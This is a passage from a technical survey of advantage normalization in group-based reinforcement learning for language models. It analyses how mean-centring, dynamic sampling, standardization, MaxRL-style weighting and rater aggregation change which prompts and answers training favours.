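| Average update from a mixed group | 11.3 | 1.54 | 0.88 |
| Weight when skipping unanimous groups | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Weight when replacing them with other prompts | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Weight when retrying the same prompt | 11.3 | 1.54 | 0.88 |

Skipping and replacing keep the relative weights that the gradient of expected reward assigns. Retrying gives the 1% prompt 13 times the weight of the 50% prompt. For groups of two or three, $q$ equals $G\,p(1-p)$, so retrying makes training optimize the average log-odds of a right answer instead of the average pass rate. On that scale, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. This finite-group bias disappears as groups grow and $q$ approaches 1, but slowly for hard prompts. At a 1% pass rate, groups need about 460 answers for 99% of them to be mixed.

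Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, state the replacement result for standardized advantages: filtering out unanimous groups rescales the objective, while other ways of choosing prompts change it. The derivation above also covers that case, because it uses only the fact that unanimous groups contribute zero. It still holds for *ReToolSQL* (2026), a system that trains a model to write database queries. *ReToolSQL* draws 12 candidate prompts for each place in the batch and fills any leftover places with zeros. However many mixed groups it finds, they are a random selection of all mixed groups, so only the common factor changes. The derivation also assumes that prompts are drawn independently. In practice, as Gong and colleagues note, training draws them without replacement, but it usually takes at most a few hundred at a time from thousands, so the draws are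 close to independent.

Descriptions of dynamic sampling do not always specify whether they use replacement or retrying. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) writes DAPO's objective as an average over prompts and groups, subject to the constraint that each group is mixed. This is replacement if the constraint applies to prompts and groups together, and retrying if it applies to the groups of each prompt separately. Bay and Yearick's simulated version of DAPO appears to retry, since every prompt draws a group at every step and the extra sampling concentrates on very easy and very hard prompts. Its rapid progress on the hardest quarter of prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how replacement would perform.

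### Filters that do change the objective

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye et al., 2025) argues that DAPO's discarding biases training "toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems". This is right about which prompts fill the batch. In the example above, the 1% prompts would take up only 5% of it. But their updates are about 13 times as large as those of the 50% prompts, and the two effects cancel. Replacing unanimous groups therefore adds no bias against hard prompts compared with skipping them.

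Their objection has more force relative to Xiong and colleagues' own goal, which is to raise the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than expected reward. That goal gives a prompt with pass rate $p$ a weight of $1/p$, and by that standard DAPO does neglect hard prompts. Their method keeps sampling a prompt until it has enough right and wrong answers or reaches a limit, then trains on a balanced selection. Balancing alone gives a prompt with a 10% pass rate about 4.6 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, close to the factor of 5 that $1/p$ gives. Davis and Recht had found in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) that sampling until correct answers turn up, and training on those, also approximately maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate.

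In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the balanced method averaged 47.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.9% for DAPO and 47.3% for GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. The method changes the prompt weights, the number of answers sampled and the precision of the baseline at once, so it is unclear from the scores which change helped.

A filter also stops being neutral when it removes mixed groups. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps only prompts where at least half the sampled answers are wrong, and reports better results than removing only unanimous groups. With mean-centred groups of eight, this rule would keep almost all of the average update from prompts with a 10% success rate, 66% at a 50% success rate and 10% at an 80% success rate. This emphasis on hard problems is deliberate, and larger groups would not remove it.

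### When half of all groups overestimate

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a different claim in *CoRPO*, that about half of all groups overestimate advantages. If the group mean is normally distributed around the expected reward, it falls below that value half the time, and every advantage in the group is then too high. In the other groups, the advantages are too low. Garg and colleagues accept that the errors average zero over all groups, so what they call a "systematic per-sample bias" is ordinary sampling noise.

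With rewards of 0 and 1, the normal approximation can also mislead. For the 10% prompt in groups of eight, the group mean falls below the pass rate only when every answer is wrong, which happens 43% of the time and produces no update. None of the groups that do change the model overestimates the advantage. Garg and colleagues warn of overestimates because they average over all groups, whereas Yang and colleagues average over only mixed groups and so warn of underestimates on hard prompts.

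CoRPO raises the baseline to a fixed threshold whenever the group mean falls below it. The argument for this is that overestimates do more harm than underestimates, because they make the model settle too early on answers it already favours. That is a hypothesis about how noise affects training, and knowing the average error is not enough to test it. Garg and colleagues are also concerned that, with graded rewards, a wrong answer can earn a positive advantage by being less bad than the rest of its group. An exact baseline would not prevent this, since a wrong answer can also score above the true expected reward. If this is a problem, it comes from the choice of objective rather than the small sample.

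### From the average update to the trained model

Calculations like these can rule out the error in mixed groups as the reason a model trained with mean-centred advantages neglects hard prompts, unless the training system retries prompts. They cannot establish that two methods with the same average update will produce the same model.

One reason is noise. Suppose a judge rewards two answers, A and B, by the toss of a coin. The gradient of expected reward and the average update are both zero, but individual updates are not, so the model's log-odds between A and B wander at random. As one answer comes to dominate, groups containing both become rare and the steps shrink, so the model can stay near an extreme for a long time. It would then strongly prefer one answer without any bias in the updates, and another run might produce the opposite preference. Noise also differs between prompts. With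 groups of eight, a prompt the model answers correctly 1% of the time gives no update 92% of the time and a very large one otherwise. A prompt it answers correctly half the time gives moderate updates almost every time. Gong and colleagues warn that large errors in the gradient can destabilize training and, in severe cases, make the policy collapse.

Real training loops also alter the update after computing the advantages. Bay and Yearick leave out clipping, which limits how far one batch can move an answer's probability, and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. A cap on the size of the whole update can shrink the rare, large contributions of hard prompts and so keep $q$ from cancelling. If the loss includes a drift penalty, the penalty still pulls the model toward the reference on a unanimous group, even though the group's advantages are zero. Skipping only the group's reward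 term keeps this pull, but replacing the group removes it, mostly for the easiest and hardest prompts. Replacement therefore changes the overall objective, even though it is neutral for the reward part.

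## Dividing by the group's spread: how group size changes the objective

Mean-centring multiplies the gradient of expected reward by the same constant for every prompt. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, multiplies the gradient by a number that depends on the prompt's pass rate and the group size. When rewards are 0 or 1, this number has an exact formula.

### The update from one group

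Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, with at least one right and one wrong. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Standardization gives each right answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong answer an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Let $u_+$ be the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the right answers and $u_-$ the same average over the wrong ones. The right answers then contribute $\tfrac{k}{G}\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ times $u_+$, which is $s\,u_+$, and the wrong answers contribute $-s\,u_-$:

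$$\text{update} = s\,(u_+ - u_-), \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The mean-centred update is $s^2(u_+ - u_-)$, so dividing by $s$ leaves a multiplier of $s$. In a group of eight with one right answer, the multiplier is 0.11 with mean-centring and 0.33 with standardization. In an evenly split group, the multipliers are 0.25 and 0.50. Standardization therefore still favours evenly split groups, but less strongly than mean-centring does.

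Bay and Yearick describe $s$ as the length of the update. This is exact in their one-parameter model, where $u_+ - u_-$ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of $u_+ - u_-$ varies from group to group, and the length of the update is $s$ times that length.

The average over groups follows from two facts. The average direction of a right answer is $\nabla p/p$, and the directions of all answers average to zero, so the average direction of a wrong answer is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The difference between them is $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$, whatever the value of $k$. The average update is therefore $w_G(p)\,\nabla p$, with

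$$w_G(p) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{G-1} \binom{G}{k} p^k (1-p)^{G-k}\, \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The sum is the average standard deviation over all groups, counting unanimous groups as zero. So for a single prompt, standardization changes the size of the average update but not its direction. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result for the average over mixed groups. The weights $w_G(p)$ matter when many prompts share one set of parameters, because they determine how much each prompt's gradient contributes to the update.

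### The limit of very large groups

As groups grow, $s$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the weight approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, conclude that GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of this arcsine function over prompts, ignoring clipping and the drift penalty. Statisticians have long used the same function to make the sampling variance of a proportion nearly the same for every value of $p$.

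On the arcsine scale, raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 54.2%. Raising it from 98% to 99% also counts the same, because the scale is symmetric between easy and hard prompts. This large-group distortion underlies the "difficulty bias" that Liu and colleagues describe.

A finite group falls short of the limit because $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, as a function of the group mean $m$, curves downward. Random variation in $m$ therefore lowers its average. The variance of $m$ is $p(1-p)/G$, and a second-order Taylor expansion gives

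$$\mathbb{E}[s] \;\approx\; \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(1 - \frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}\right)$$

Bay and Yearick call the exact ratio $\mathbb{E}[s]/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ the gradient fidelity. The same ratio, written $\mathbb{E}[s]/\sigma$, sets the average size of standardized scores in the classical theory above. The table gives the fidelity for groups of eight, then the group sizes Bay and Yearick calculate for three levels of fidelity.

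| Pass rate | Fidelity at $G=8$ | $G$ for 90% | $G$ for 95% | $G$ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 90% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 70% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 54% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

The approximation works well in the first row and poorly in the last, where it gives 67% at $G=8$ when the true value is 54%. At a 5% pass rate, two thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer, and a Taylor expansion around $p$ is inaccurate for such groups. At a 1% pass rate the approximation fails, giving a fidelity of −58% when the true value is 26%.

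Bay and Yearick conclude from these figures that using one group size for all prompts gives too few samples to the easiest and hardest ones. That follows if the goal is the arcsine function, but a fidelity of 54% is not in itself a defect when the goal is expected reward.

### Small groups stay close to expected reward

For groups of two, the formula gives $w_2(p) = 1$ at every pass rate, so the average standardized update is exactly the gradient of expected reward. For groups of three it gives $\sqrt2$, again at every pass rate. The first group size at which standardization changes the relative weights of prompts is four:

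$$w_4(p) = \sqrt3 - (2\sqrt3 - 3)\,p(1-p)$$

This ranges only from 1.62 at a 50% pass rate to 1.73 near 0% or 100%. The next table shows how much weight hard prompts get relative to a prompt with a 50% pass rate. With the gradient of expected reward, every cell would be 1.00.

| Group size | 5% pass rate | 1% pass rate | Pass rate near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
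| 8 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 16 | 1.69 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 2.19 | 3.39 | 4.00 |
| Unlimited | 2.29 | 5.03 | no upper limit |

In a mixed group, $s$ is at least $\sqrt{G-1}/G$ and at most one half, so $w_G(p)$ lies between $2(G-1)/G$ and $\sqrt{G-1}$. The weight approaches the upper bound as the pass rate approaches zero, because nearly all mixed groups then have exactly one right answer. The weight at a 50% pass rate never exceeds 2, so the ratio of the hardest prompts' weight to that weight grows roughly as $\sqrt{G}/2$.

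Integrating $w_G$ gives the function of the pass rate that training maximizes on average. If we rescale each function to run from 0 to 1, the one for groups of four differs from the plain pass rate by at most 0.005. The largest gap is 0.023 for groups of eight and 0.105 for the arcsine function. Training with groups of four therefore maximizes something very close to expected reward, even though it divides by the standard deviation.

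The distribution of difficulty in real data also matters. Using the solve rates recorded in Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that prompts with solve rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update under mean-centring and 24.7% under standardization in very large groups. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, so standardization increased the share by only about a quarter as much. These figures come from the one-parameter model, in which prompts share nothing and every gradient has the size $p(1-p)$. A language model's gradients could be distributed differently.

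Using larger groups therefore makes GRPO less biased if the target is the arcsine gradient, but not if the target is the gradient of expected reward. Larger groups reduce the noise in either case.

### Why a group of G answers can produce only a polynomial

Standardization is one of many rules that assign advantages using only the number of right answers in the group. All such rules share a limitation, which becomes visible when we follow a single answer. Suppose $j$ of the other $G-1$ answers are right. Let $d_j$ be the gap between the advantage this answer would get if it were right and the advantage it would get if it were wrong. Its average contribution is then $d_j\,\nabla p$. The number of other right answers follows a binomial distribution, so

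$$w(p) = \sum_{j=0}^{G-1} d_j \binom{G-1}{j} p^j (1-p)^{G-1-j}$$

This is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $G-1$, written in Bernstein form. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, proves the result for rules that weight the right answers by a function of how many there are. Davis and Recht had earlier derived a version with separate weights for right and wrong answers.

The formula explains the behaviour of very small groups. For standardization,

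$$d_j = \sqrt{\frac{G-1-j}{j+1}} + \sqrt{\frac{j}{G-j}}$$

With $G=2$ both gaps are 1, and with $G=3$ all three are $\sqrt2$. Their weighted average is therefore the same at every pass rate. With $G=4$ the gaps are 1.73, 1.58, 1.58 and 1.73, so the weight is slightly larger when the pass rate is near 0 or 1.

An exact correction is also impossible, because a polynomial stays finite at $p=0$, where its value is $d_0$, while the arcsine weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. So no rule based on the number of right answers in a group of fixed size can have the arcsine gradient as its average, including one that multiplies the advantages by a factor like Hedges's. A better choice of $d_j$ could bring the average closer over a range of pass rates. To maximize another function $h(p)$, Davis and Recht set $d_j = h'(j/(G-1))$. The error shrinks as $1/G$ if $h$ is smooth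 enough, but this guarantee does not cover the arcsine function, whose slope is infinite at both ends.

A group of $G$ answers can target an objective without bias if the objective is a polynomial of degree $G$ or less. For example, groups of eight can target the probability that at least one of eight answers is right. For other objectives, a trainer can let the number of samples vary. Davis and Recht show that sampling until enough right answers turn up can follow the gradient of $\log p$ exactly on average, which no group of fixed size can do. The drawback is that a prompt with a 1% pass rate takes about 100 samples for each right answer.

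### Dividing by the number of right answers

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, a method that aims to maximize $\log p$ with a fixed number of samples. The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p/p$, which equals the average gradient of the right answers' log-probabilities. MaxRL estimates it by averaging these gradients over the right answers in the group, and makes no update if there are none. The ordinary policy gradient divides the same sum by $G$ instead of by the number of right answers.

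A group contains at least one right answer with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, so the average update is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}\,\nabla p$$

As an estimate of the log-likelihood gradient, this is too small by the fraction $(1-p)^G$. For a prompt with a 5% pass rate and groups of eight, two thirds of the gradient is missing. But the logarithm has the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

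where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ answers are all wrong. The derivative of the first $G$ terms is $1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{G-1}$, which equals the weight above. MaxRL is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of $\log p$ and an exactly unbiased estimate of the gradient of the series cut off after $G$ terms. With one term the objective is expected reward, and each additional sample adds a term.

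The version Tajwar and colleagues use in practice also subtracts the group mean and skips groups without a right answer, which leaves its objective with one fewer term. Like standardization, it matches expected reward at $G=2$, but the two methods differ in larger groups. In groups of eight, MaxRL gives the hardest prompts 3.5 times the weight of a prompt with a 50% pass rate, while standardization gives them 1.43 times the weight. For nearly solved prompts, MaxRL's weight falls to about half its value at 50%, while standardization's rises to the same 1.43 times. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this extra weight on easy prompts helps explain why GRPO-trained models lose variety in their answers, but they leave the analysis to future work.

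Two other methods lead to nearly the same objective. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides a fixed amount of reward equally among a group's right answers. Its exact objective is also indexed by $G-1$, with a logarithm as the limit. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) replaces standardized scores with a softmax, which gives each answer a share that rises exponentially with its reward, at a rate set by a temperature. At high temperatures the method approaches expected reward, and as the temperature goes to zero its weight becomes exactly that of MaxRL with $G-1$ terms.

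The choice of weights can matter more than the number of samples. Tajwar and colleagues trained a small transformer with about three million parameters to solve mazes, using between four and 128 samples per prompt. RLOO with 128 samples did worse than MaxRL with four, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. But the runs kept the other settings the same, and MaxRL makes larger updates on hard prompts, so part of its lead may have come from update size. Zheng raises this concern about comparisons between objectives in general and proposes matching update sizes first. The concern also applies to GRPO, because in groups of eight, standardized updates are on average 2.1 to 3.0 times as large as mean-centred ones, depending on the pass rate.

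Zheng turns MaxRL into a continuous family, RL2ML, whose large-group weight is $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives expected reward, $\gamma=1$ gives the log-likelihood, and higher values favour hard prompts even more. If $K$ of the $G$ answers are right, each right answer gets the coefficient

$$\frac{\Gamma(G+\gamma)\,\Gamma(K)}{\Gamma(G)\,\Gamma(K+\gamma)}$$

and the resulting update is exactly unbiased for a truncated objective, as in MaxRL. At $\gamma=1$ the coefficient is $G/K$. The setting $\gamma = 1/2$ is a useful comparison because its large-group weight on hard prompts, $1/\sqrt p$, is nearly the same as GRPO's. Yet in groups of eight it gives the hardest prompts 2.2 times the weight of a 50% prompt, compared with GRPO's 1.43. Two rules with almost the same limit on hard prompts can thus be far apart at the group sizes people use.

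Zheng does not recommend getting as close to the log-likelihood as possible, because raising $\gamma$ amplifies groups with one or two right answers, which are also the noisiest. The best $\gamma$ depends on that noise, on the measure of success and on how easily each prompt's pass rate moves. The argument is mathematical and uses stylized examples instead of language model training.

### Bias or a different objective

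Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO's gradient a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. They also analyze GRPO as maximizing a different function. Both descriptions are correct for rewards of 0 and 1, but they lead to different expectations about what training will do.

The argument for calling this a different objective is that doing so predicts the average path of training. For each group size, the average update follows the gradient of a definite function of the pass rate, so nothing accumulates from step to step as an uncorrected error would. All these functions increase with $p$. Davis and Recht point out that maximizing any of them is therefore the same problem for a single prompt, and that a model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach the same optimum under each. They compare choosing among these functions to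 choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, and see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate.

Any continuous weight $w(p)$ is the derivative of some function of $p$, so every rule based on the number of right answers has an objective, whether or not anyone wanted it. MaxRL's designers derived their rule from a stated goal. GRPO's designers standardized rewards to put them on a common scale, and the objective that results for groups of eight is a by-product. It also changes if someone doubles the group size to make better use of the hardware. An engineer who set out to maximize expected reward has good reason to call this unplanned change of objective a bias.

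An objective that explicitly includes the group size $G$ is more useful for predicting a trained model's behaviour, while "bias" relative to a named target is the better description when judging whether a method does what its designer intended.

### Graded rewards

With three or more reward levels, the second description can fail. Hernandez and colleagues show this for their softmax rule with groups of two. If the average update were the gradient of some function of the answer probabilities, two of its cross-derivatives would have to be equal, but in their example one is $-1/15$ and the other is $1/15$. For standardized groups of two, the corresponding values are $-1$ and $1$, so the average update is not the gradient of any function of the policy.

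Standardization can also change the direction of the average update. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and groups of two. Standardization then keeps only the sign of each difference in reward, and the average update no longer points along the gradient of expected reward. The error can therefore alter the balance between competing answers to the same prompt as well as the balance between prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average update for a prompt always points along the gradient.

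In very large groups the average update points in the right direction again. It equals $\nabla\mu/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the prompt's expected reward and $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation of its rewards. This is still generally not the gradient of any function, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole distribution of rewards, not only on $\mu$. Hernandez and colleagues prove that the softmax rule's large-group update does have an exact objective, the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward.

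Small groups can also have an exact objective when rewards are graded. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL by treating every threshold between 0 and 1 as a separate pass mark. At each threshold, the answers above it share one unit of credit equally. For rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, all three answers share the credit up to 0.2, the best two share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best answer gets all of it from 0.5 to 1. The answers' weights are therefore 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72. The resulting update is unbiased for an objective truncated after $G$ terms, or $G-1$ if the trainer also subtracts the group's average weight.

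The general result for standardization with graded rewards comes from *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares GRPO with PPO for training models on long conversations. *SocialRL* proves that, after rescaling, GRPO's average update differs from the policy gradient by an amount of order $1/G$. The proof assumes conversations with a fixed number of turns, independent samples, rewards whose higher moments are finite, and a standard deviation that stays above zero as groups grow.

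An error of order $1/G$ can still be large if its constant is large. One part of it has a simple approximation. The component of the standardized scores that follows the true standardized rewards shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{\sigma} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\kappa + 3}{8G}$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the true standardized rewards, which is high when rewards have rare extreme values. For rewards of 0 and 1, $\kappa + 3$ equals $1/(p(1-p))$, which recovers the correction for pass rates. Normally distributed rewards have a kurtosis of 3, so groups of eight lose about 9% by this formula and 10% exactly. At a 5% pass rate the kurtosis is 18, and the exact loss in groups of eight is 46%. A reward model that gives most answers similar scores and a few answers extreme ones would behave more like the second case.

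## Which answer wins: calculations with graded and conflicting preferences

When rewards are 0 or 1, standardization changes how much each prompt counts, but on average it still pushes toward the right answer. When rewards are graded or raters disagree, it can change which answer wins. Vojnovic and Yun provide a way to calculate this by deriving GRPO's stationary policies, where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

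### Where training comes to rest

Their main quantity is an answer's group-relative preference. This is the standardized advantage the answer would get on average in a group whose other $G-1$ members come from the current policy $\pi$:

$$a_G(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_1 - \bar r}{s}\;\middle|\; y_1 = y\right]$$

It depends on the policy as well as the answer, because the same answer scores higher among weak rivals. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Standardized advantages average zero over the policy's own answers, so the stationary condition reduces to

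$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - a_G(y)/\beta}$$

for every answer that keeps some probability. An answer's advantage must end up below $\beta$. Training raises a good answer's probability until most of its rivals are copies of itself, and its advantage over them shrinks.

Standard training from human feedback leads to a different formula:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

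Here each additional $\beta$ of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7, and the group has no effect. GRPO replaces the reward with a standardized score, and its penalty has a different gradient from the one its designers intended. They meant the penalty to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the reference model, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stationary policy the penalty's gradient is that of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. They call this "reverse KL", a name that *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives to the divergence from the policy to the reference model.

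The penalty's form matters most for bad answers. With $\beta = 0.04$, an answer whose average score is −1 keeps 1/26 of its reference probability. Exponential weighting of the same scores would leave it with about one 72-billionth, relative to an answer with a score of zero. Vojnovic and Yun find that if GRPO used the intended divergence and only subtracted the group mean, its result would be similar to standard training's.

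### Groups of two and very large groups

In a group of two, standardized advantages depend only on which reward is higher, so an answer's group-relative preference is the probability that it earns more than another sampled answer, minus the probability that it earns less. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this difference matches, up to constants, the reward term in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023). That method trains a model to predict which of two answers a random person would prefer, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

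In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) connect groups of two to DPO, which also contrasts a better answer with a worse one. They argue that group size mainly affects the noise in this contrast and does not change its average. With rewards of 0 and 1, this holds for the direction of each prompt's average update, but not for the weights of different prompts. It does not hold for graded rewards that vary from one scoring to the next.

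As groups grow, the size of the rewards starts to matter again. The group-relative preference approaches

$$a_\infty(y) = \frac{r(y) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's average reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward under the current policy. All answers share the same divisor, so the answer with the highest average reward has the highest score.

For two answers, Vojnovic and Yun solve the stationary condition exactly. Let $q$ be the reference probability of the better answer, A. Let $\gamma$ be its margin, the probability that it wins a pairing against B minus the probability that it loses. For groups of two, with $c = \beta/\gamma$,

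$$\pi(A) = \tfrac12\left(1 - c + \sqrt{(1-c)^2 + 4cq}\right)$$

For very large groups, if each answer always earns the same reward,

$$\pi(A) = \frac{1 + 2\beta^2 q + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 q(1-q)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

With fixed rewards, $\gamma$ is 1, and the gap between the two rewards appears in neither formula. At $\beta = 0.04$, A ends up with at least 96% of the probability in groups of two and at least 99.8% in very large groups, however unlikely the reference model made it, provided $q$ is not zero. Large groups give a more extreme result because dividing by $\sigma$ has the same effect as weakening the penalty to $\beta\sigma$, and $\sigma$ falls as the policy concentrates on one answer. Under exponential weighting, the gap strongly affects the result. If the reference probability of A is 10%, a reward gap of 0.1 gives A 58% of the probability, and a gap of 1 gives it nearly 100%.

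### An example where group size picks the winner

Suppose answer A always earns a reward of 1. Answer B earns 0 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, drawn independently each time B appears, as when a different rater scores every answer. B has the higher average reward, 1.2, but A scores higher in 60% of pairings. The table gives A's average advantage when the policy is equally likely to produce either answer. B's average advantage has the same size and the opposite sign. The last column gives A's stationary probability under standardization, with $\beta = 0.04$ and a reference model that is also equally likely to produce either answer.

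| Group size | A's advantage, standardized | A's advantage, mean-centred | A's stationary probability, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 91% |
| 4 | +0.09 | −0.08 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 28% or 96% |
| 64 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 12% |
| Unlimited | −0.10 | −0.10 | 12% |

Mean-centring favours B at every group size, because its average update follows expected reward. Standardization favours A in small groups and B in large ones, so the finite-group bias here is big enough to reverse the learned preference.

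The reversal comes from groups with a single B. In a group of four with three As, A scores +0.58 if B earns 0 and −0.58 if B earns 3. B's gain of 2 counts no more than its loss of 1, so only how often each answer wins matters, and A wins more often. A larger group usually contains several Bs, some with 0 and some with 3. Normalization then divides all their rewards by the same standard deviation, so a 3 counts for more than a 0.

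The number of Bs in a group also depends on how common B is, so the outcome can depend on the starting policy. Without a penalty, A wins from any starting point in groups of two or four. In groups of eight, the average update favours whichever answer starts with more than about half the probability. In groups of 64, B wins if it starts above roughly 5%. At any finite group size, if B is rare enough, a group that contains it nearly always contains only one, and B loses probability even though its average reward is higher.

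A penalty of 0.04 is too weak to remove this dependence in groups of eight, so that row has two stationary probabilities. An evenly split model starts almost exactly on the dividing line, so whether it ends near 28% or 96% depends on chance.

The example depends on B's lopsided rewards. If every answer's reward is its own average plus independent noise from the same distribution, the answer with the higher average never loses most of its pairings. Such noise can still do harm. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that standardization magnifies tiny differences, which may be mostly noise, into scores of order one when a group's answers are almost equally good. In its experiments, removing the division by the standard deviation improved results with graded, noisy rewards and made little difference with 0/1 rewards in mathematics.

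### One rater for the whole group

Now suppose the same numbers describe how different people score the answers, and one randomly chosen rater scores every answer in a group. Six raters in ten give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The other four give A 1 and B 3. Each answer's distribution of rewards is the same as before, but all the Bs in a group now receive the same reward.

Within a group, rewards therefore take only two values. For a rater who prefers B, the rewards differ by 2, twice as much as for the other raters, but the group's standard deviation is also twice as large. By Bay and Yearick's identity, the update has the same size for every rater, and its direction depends on which answer the rater prefers. The average update is thus $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ times the update for a prompt where A is right and B is wrong.

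That favours A at every group size. With an evenly split policy, A's average advantage is 0.10 in groups of two, 0.16 in groups of four and 0.20 in the large-group limit. With the same penalty as before, A's stationary probability rises from 91% in groups of two to 99% in very large groups. Mean-centring still favours B, by the amounts in the table, because it adds up the raters' gaps without rescaling them.

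This distortion occurs in large groups. Sampling more answers measures each rater's own mean and spread more precisely, so each rater's preference counts equally, however strong it is. With separate raters, a large group mixes everyone's scores before dividing, so strong preferences keep their weight. The first method takes an average of ratios and the second a ratio of averages, which generally differ even when nothing is estimated from a sample.

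Adding raters to each group can change which answer wins, even where adding answers cannot. Suppose two raters score every answer and training uses their average. Both raters give B a 0 36% of the time, and otherwise B's reward exceeds 1, so B wins at every group size. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies a case with the same shared-rater structure, in which one random event determines the scores of all the forecasts in a group.

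### Head counts and averages

With a shared rater, standardization follows majority rule between two answers, and mean-centring follows average utility if the raters' scores measure utility on a common scale. When separate raters score the answers in a group of two, the result is close to majority rule but can differ from it, because the scores being compared come from different people. Suppose a generous rater gives A 8 and B 9, and a harsh one gives A 2 and B 3. Both prefer B, but B wins only three of the four possible pairings.

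*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the case for averages with a hypothetical college-advice chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving out the grant helps them slightly but badly hurts the minority who depend on it. Economists call the possible loss from relying on rankings "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total that a voting rule achieves. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that distortion has no upper limit unless utilities are normalized. In the example with A and B, the ratio is 1.2, but if B's reward of 3 became 300, the ratio would be 120 and A would still win 60% of pairings.

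An average, however, lets a few people with extreme scores decide for everyone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. People may also use the scale differently, so one person's 3 need not reflect a stronger preference than another's 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy article, addresses this problem for combining both people's utilities and moral theories. It tentatively recommends scaling each person's or theory's scores to the same variance as the best way to give each "equal say".

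That resembles GRPO with one rater per group, but the article recommends equalizing variance across all the decisions someone might face. It rejects equalizing variance separately within each decision, partly because this can produce cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and partly because it prevents anyone from caring more about one decision than another. Both objections apply to GRPO, which standardizes within each prompt. Dividing each rater's scores by that person's spread over many prompts would avoid the second objection, but would require many scores from every rater.

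In many systems the choice comes earlier, when the reward model learns from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a model ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. This voting rule, called Borda count, is the same as majority rule when there are only two answers. A reward model trained on comparisons by the ten raters above would therefore score A higher than B, and mean-centring would then favour A too. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Removing the division by the standard deviation therefore preserves the strength of people's preferences only if the rewards already reflect it.

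### What the calculation leaves out

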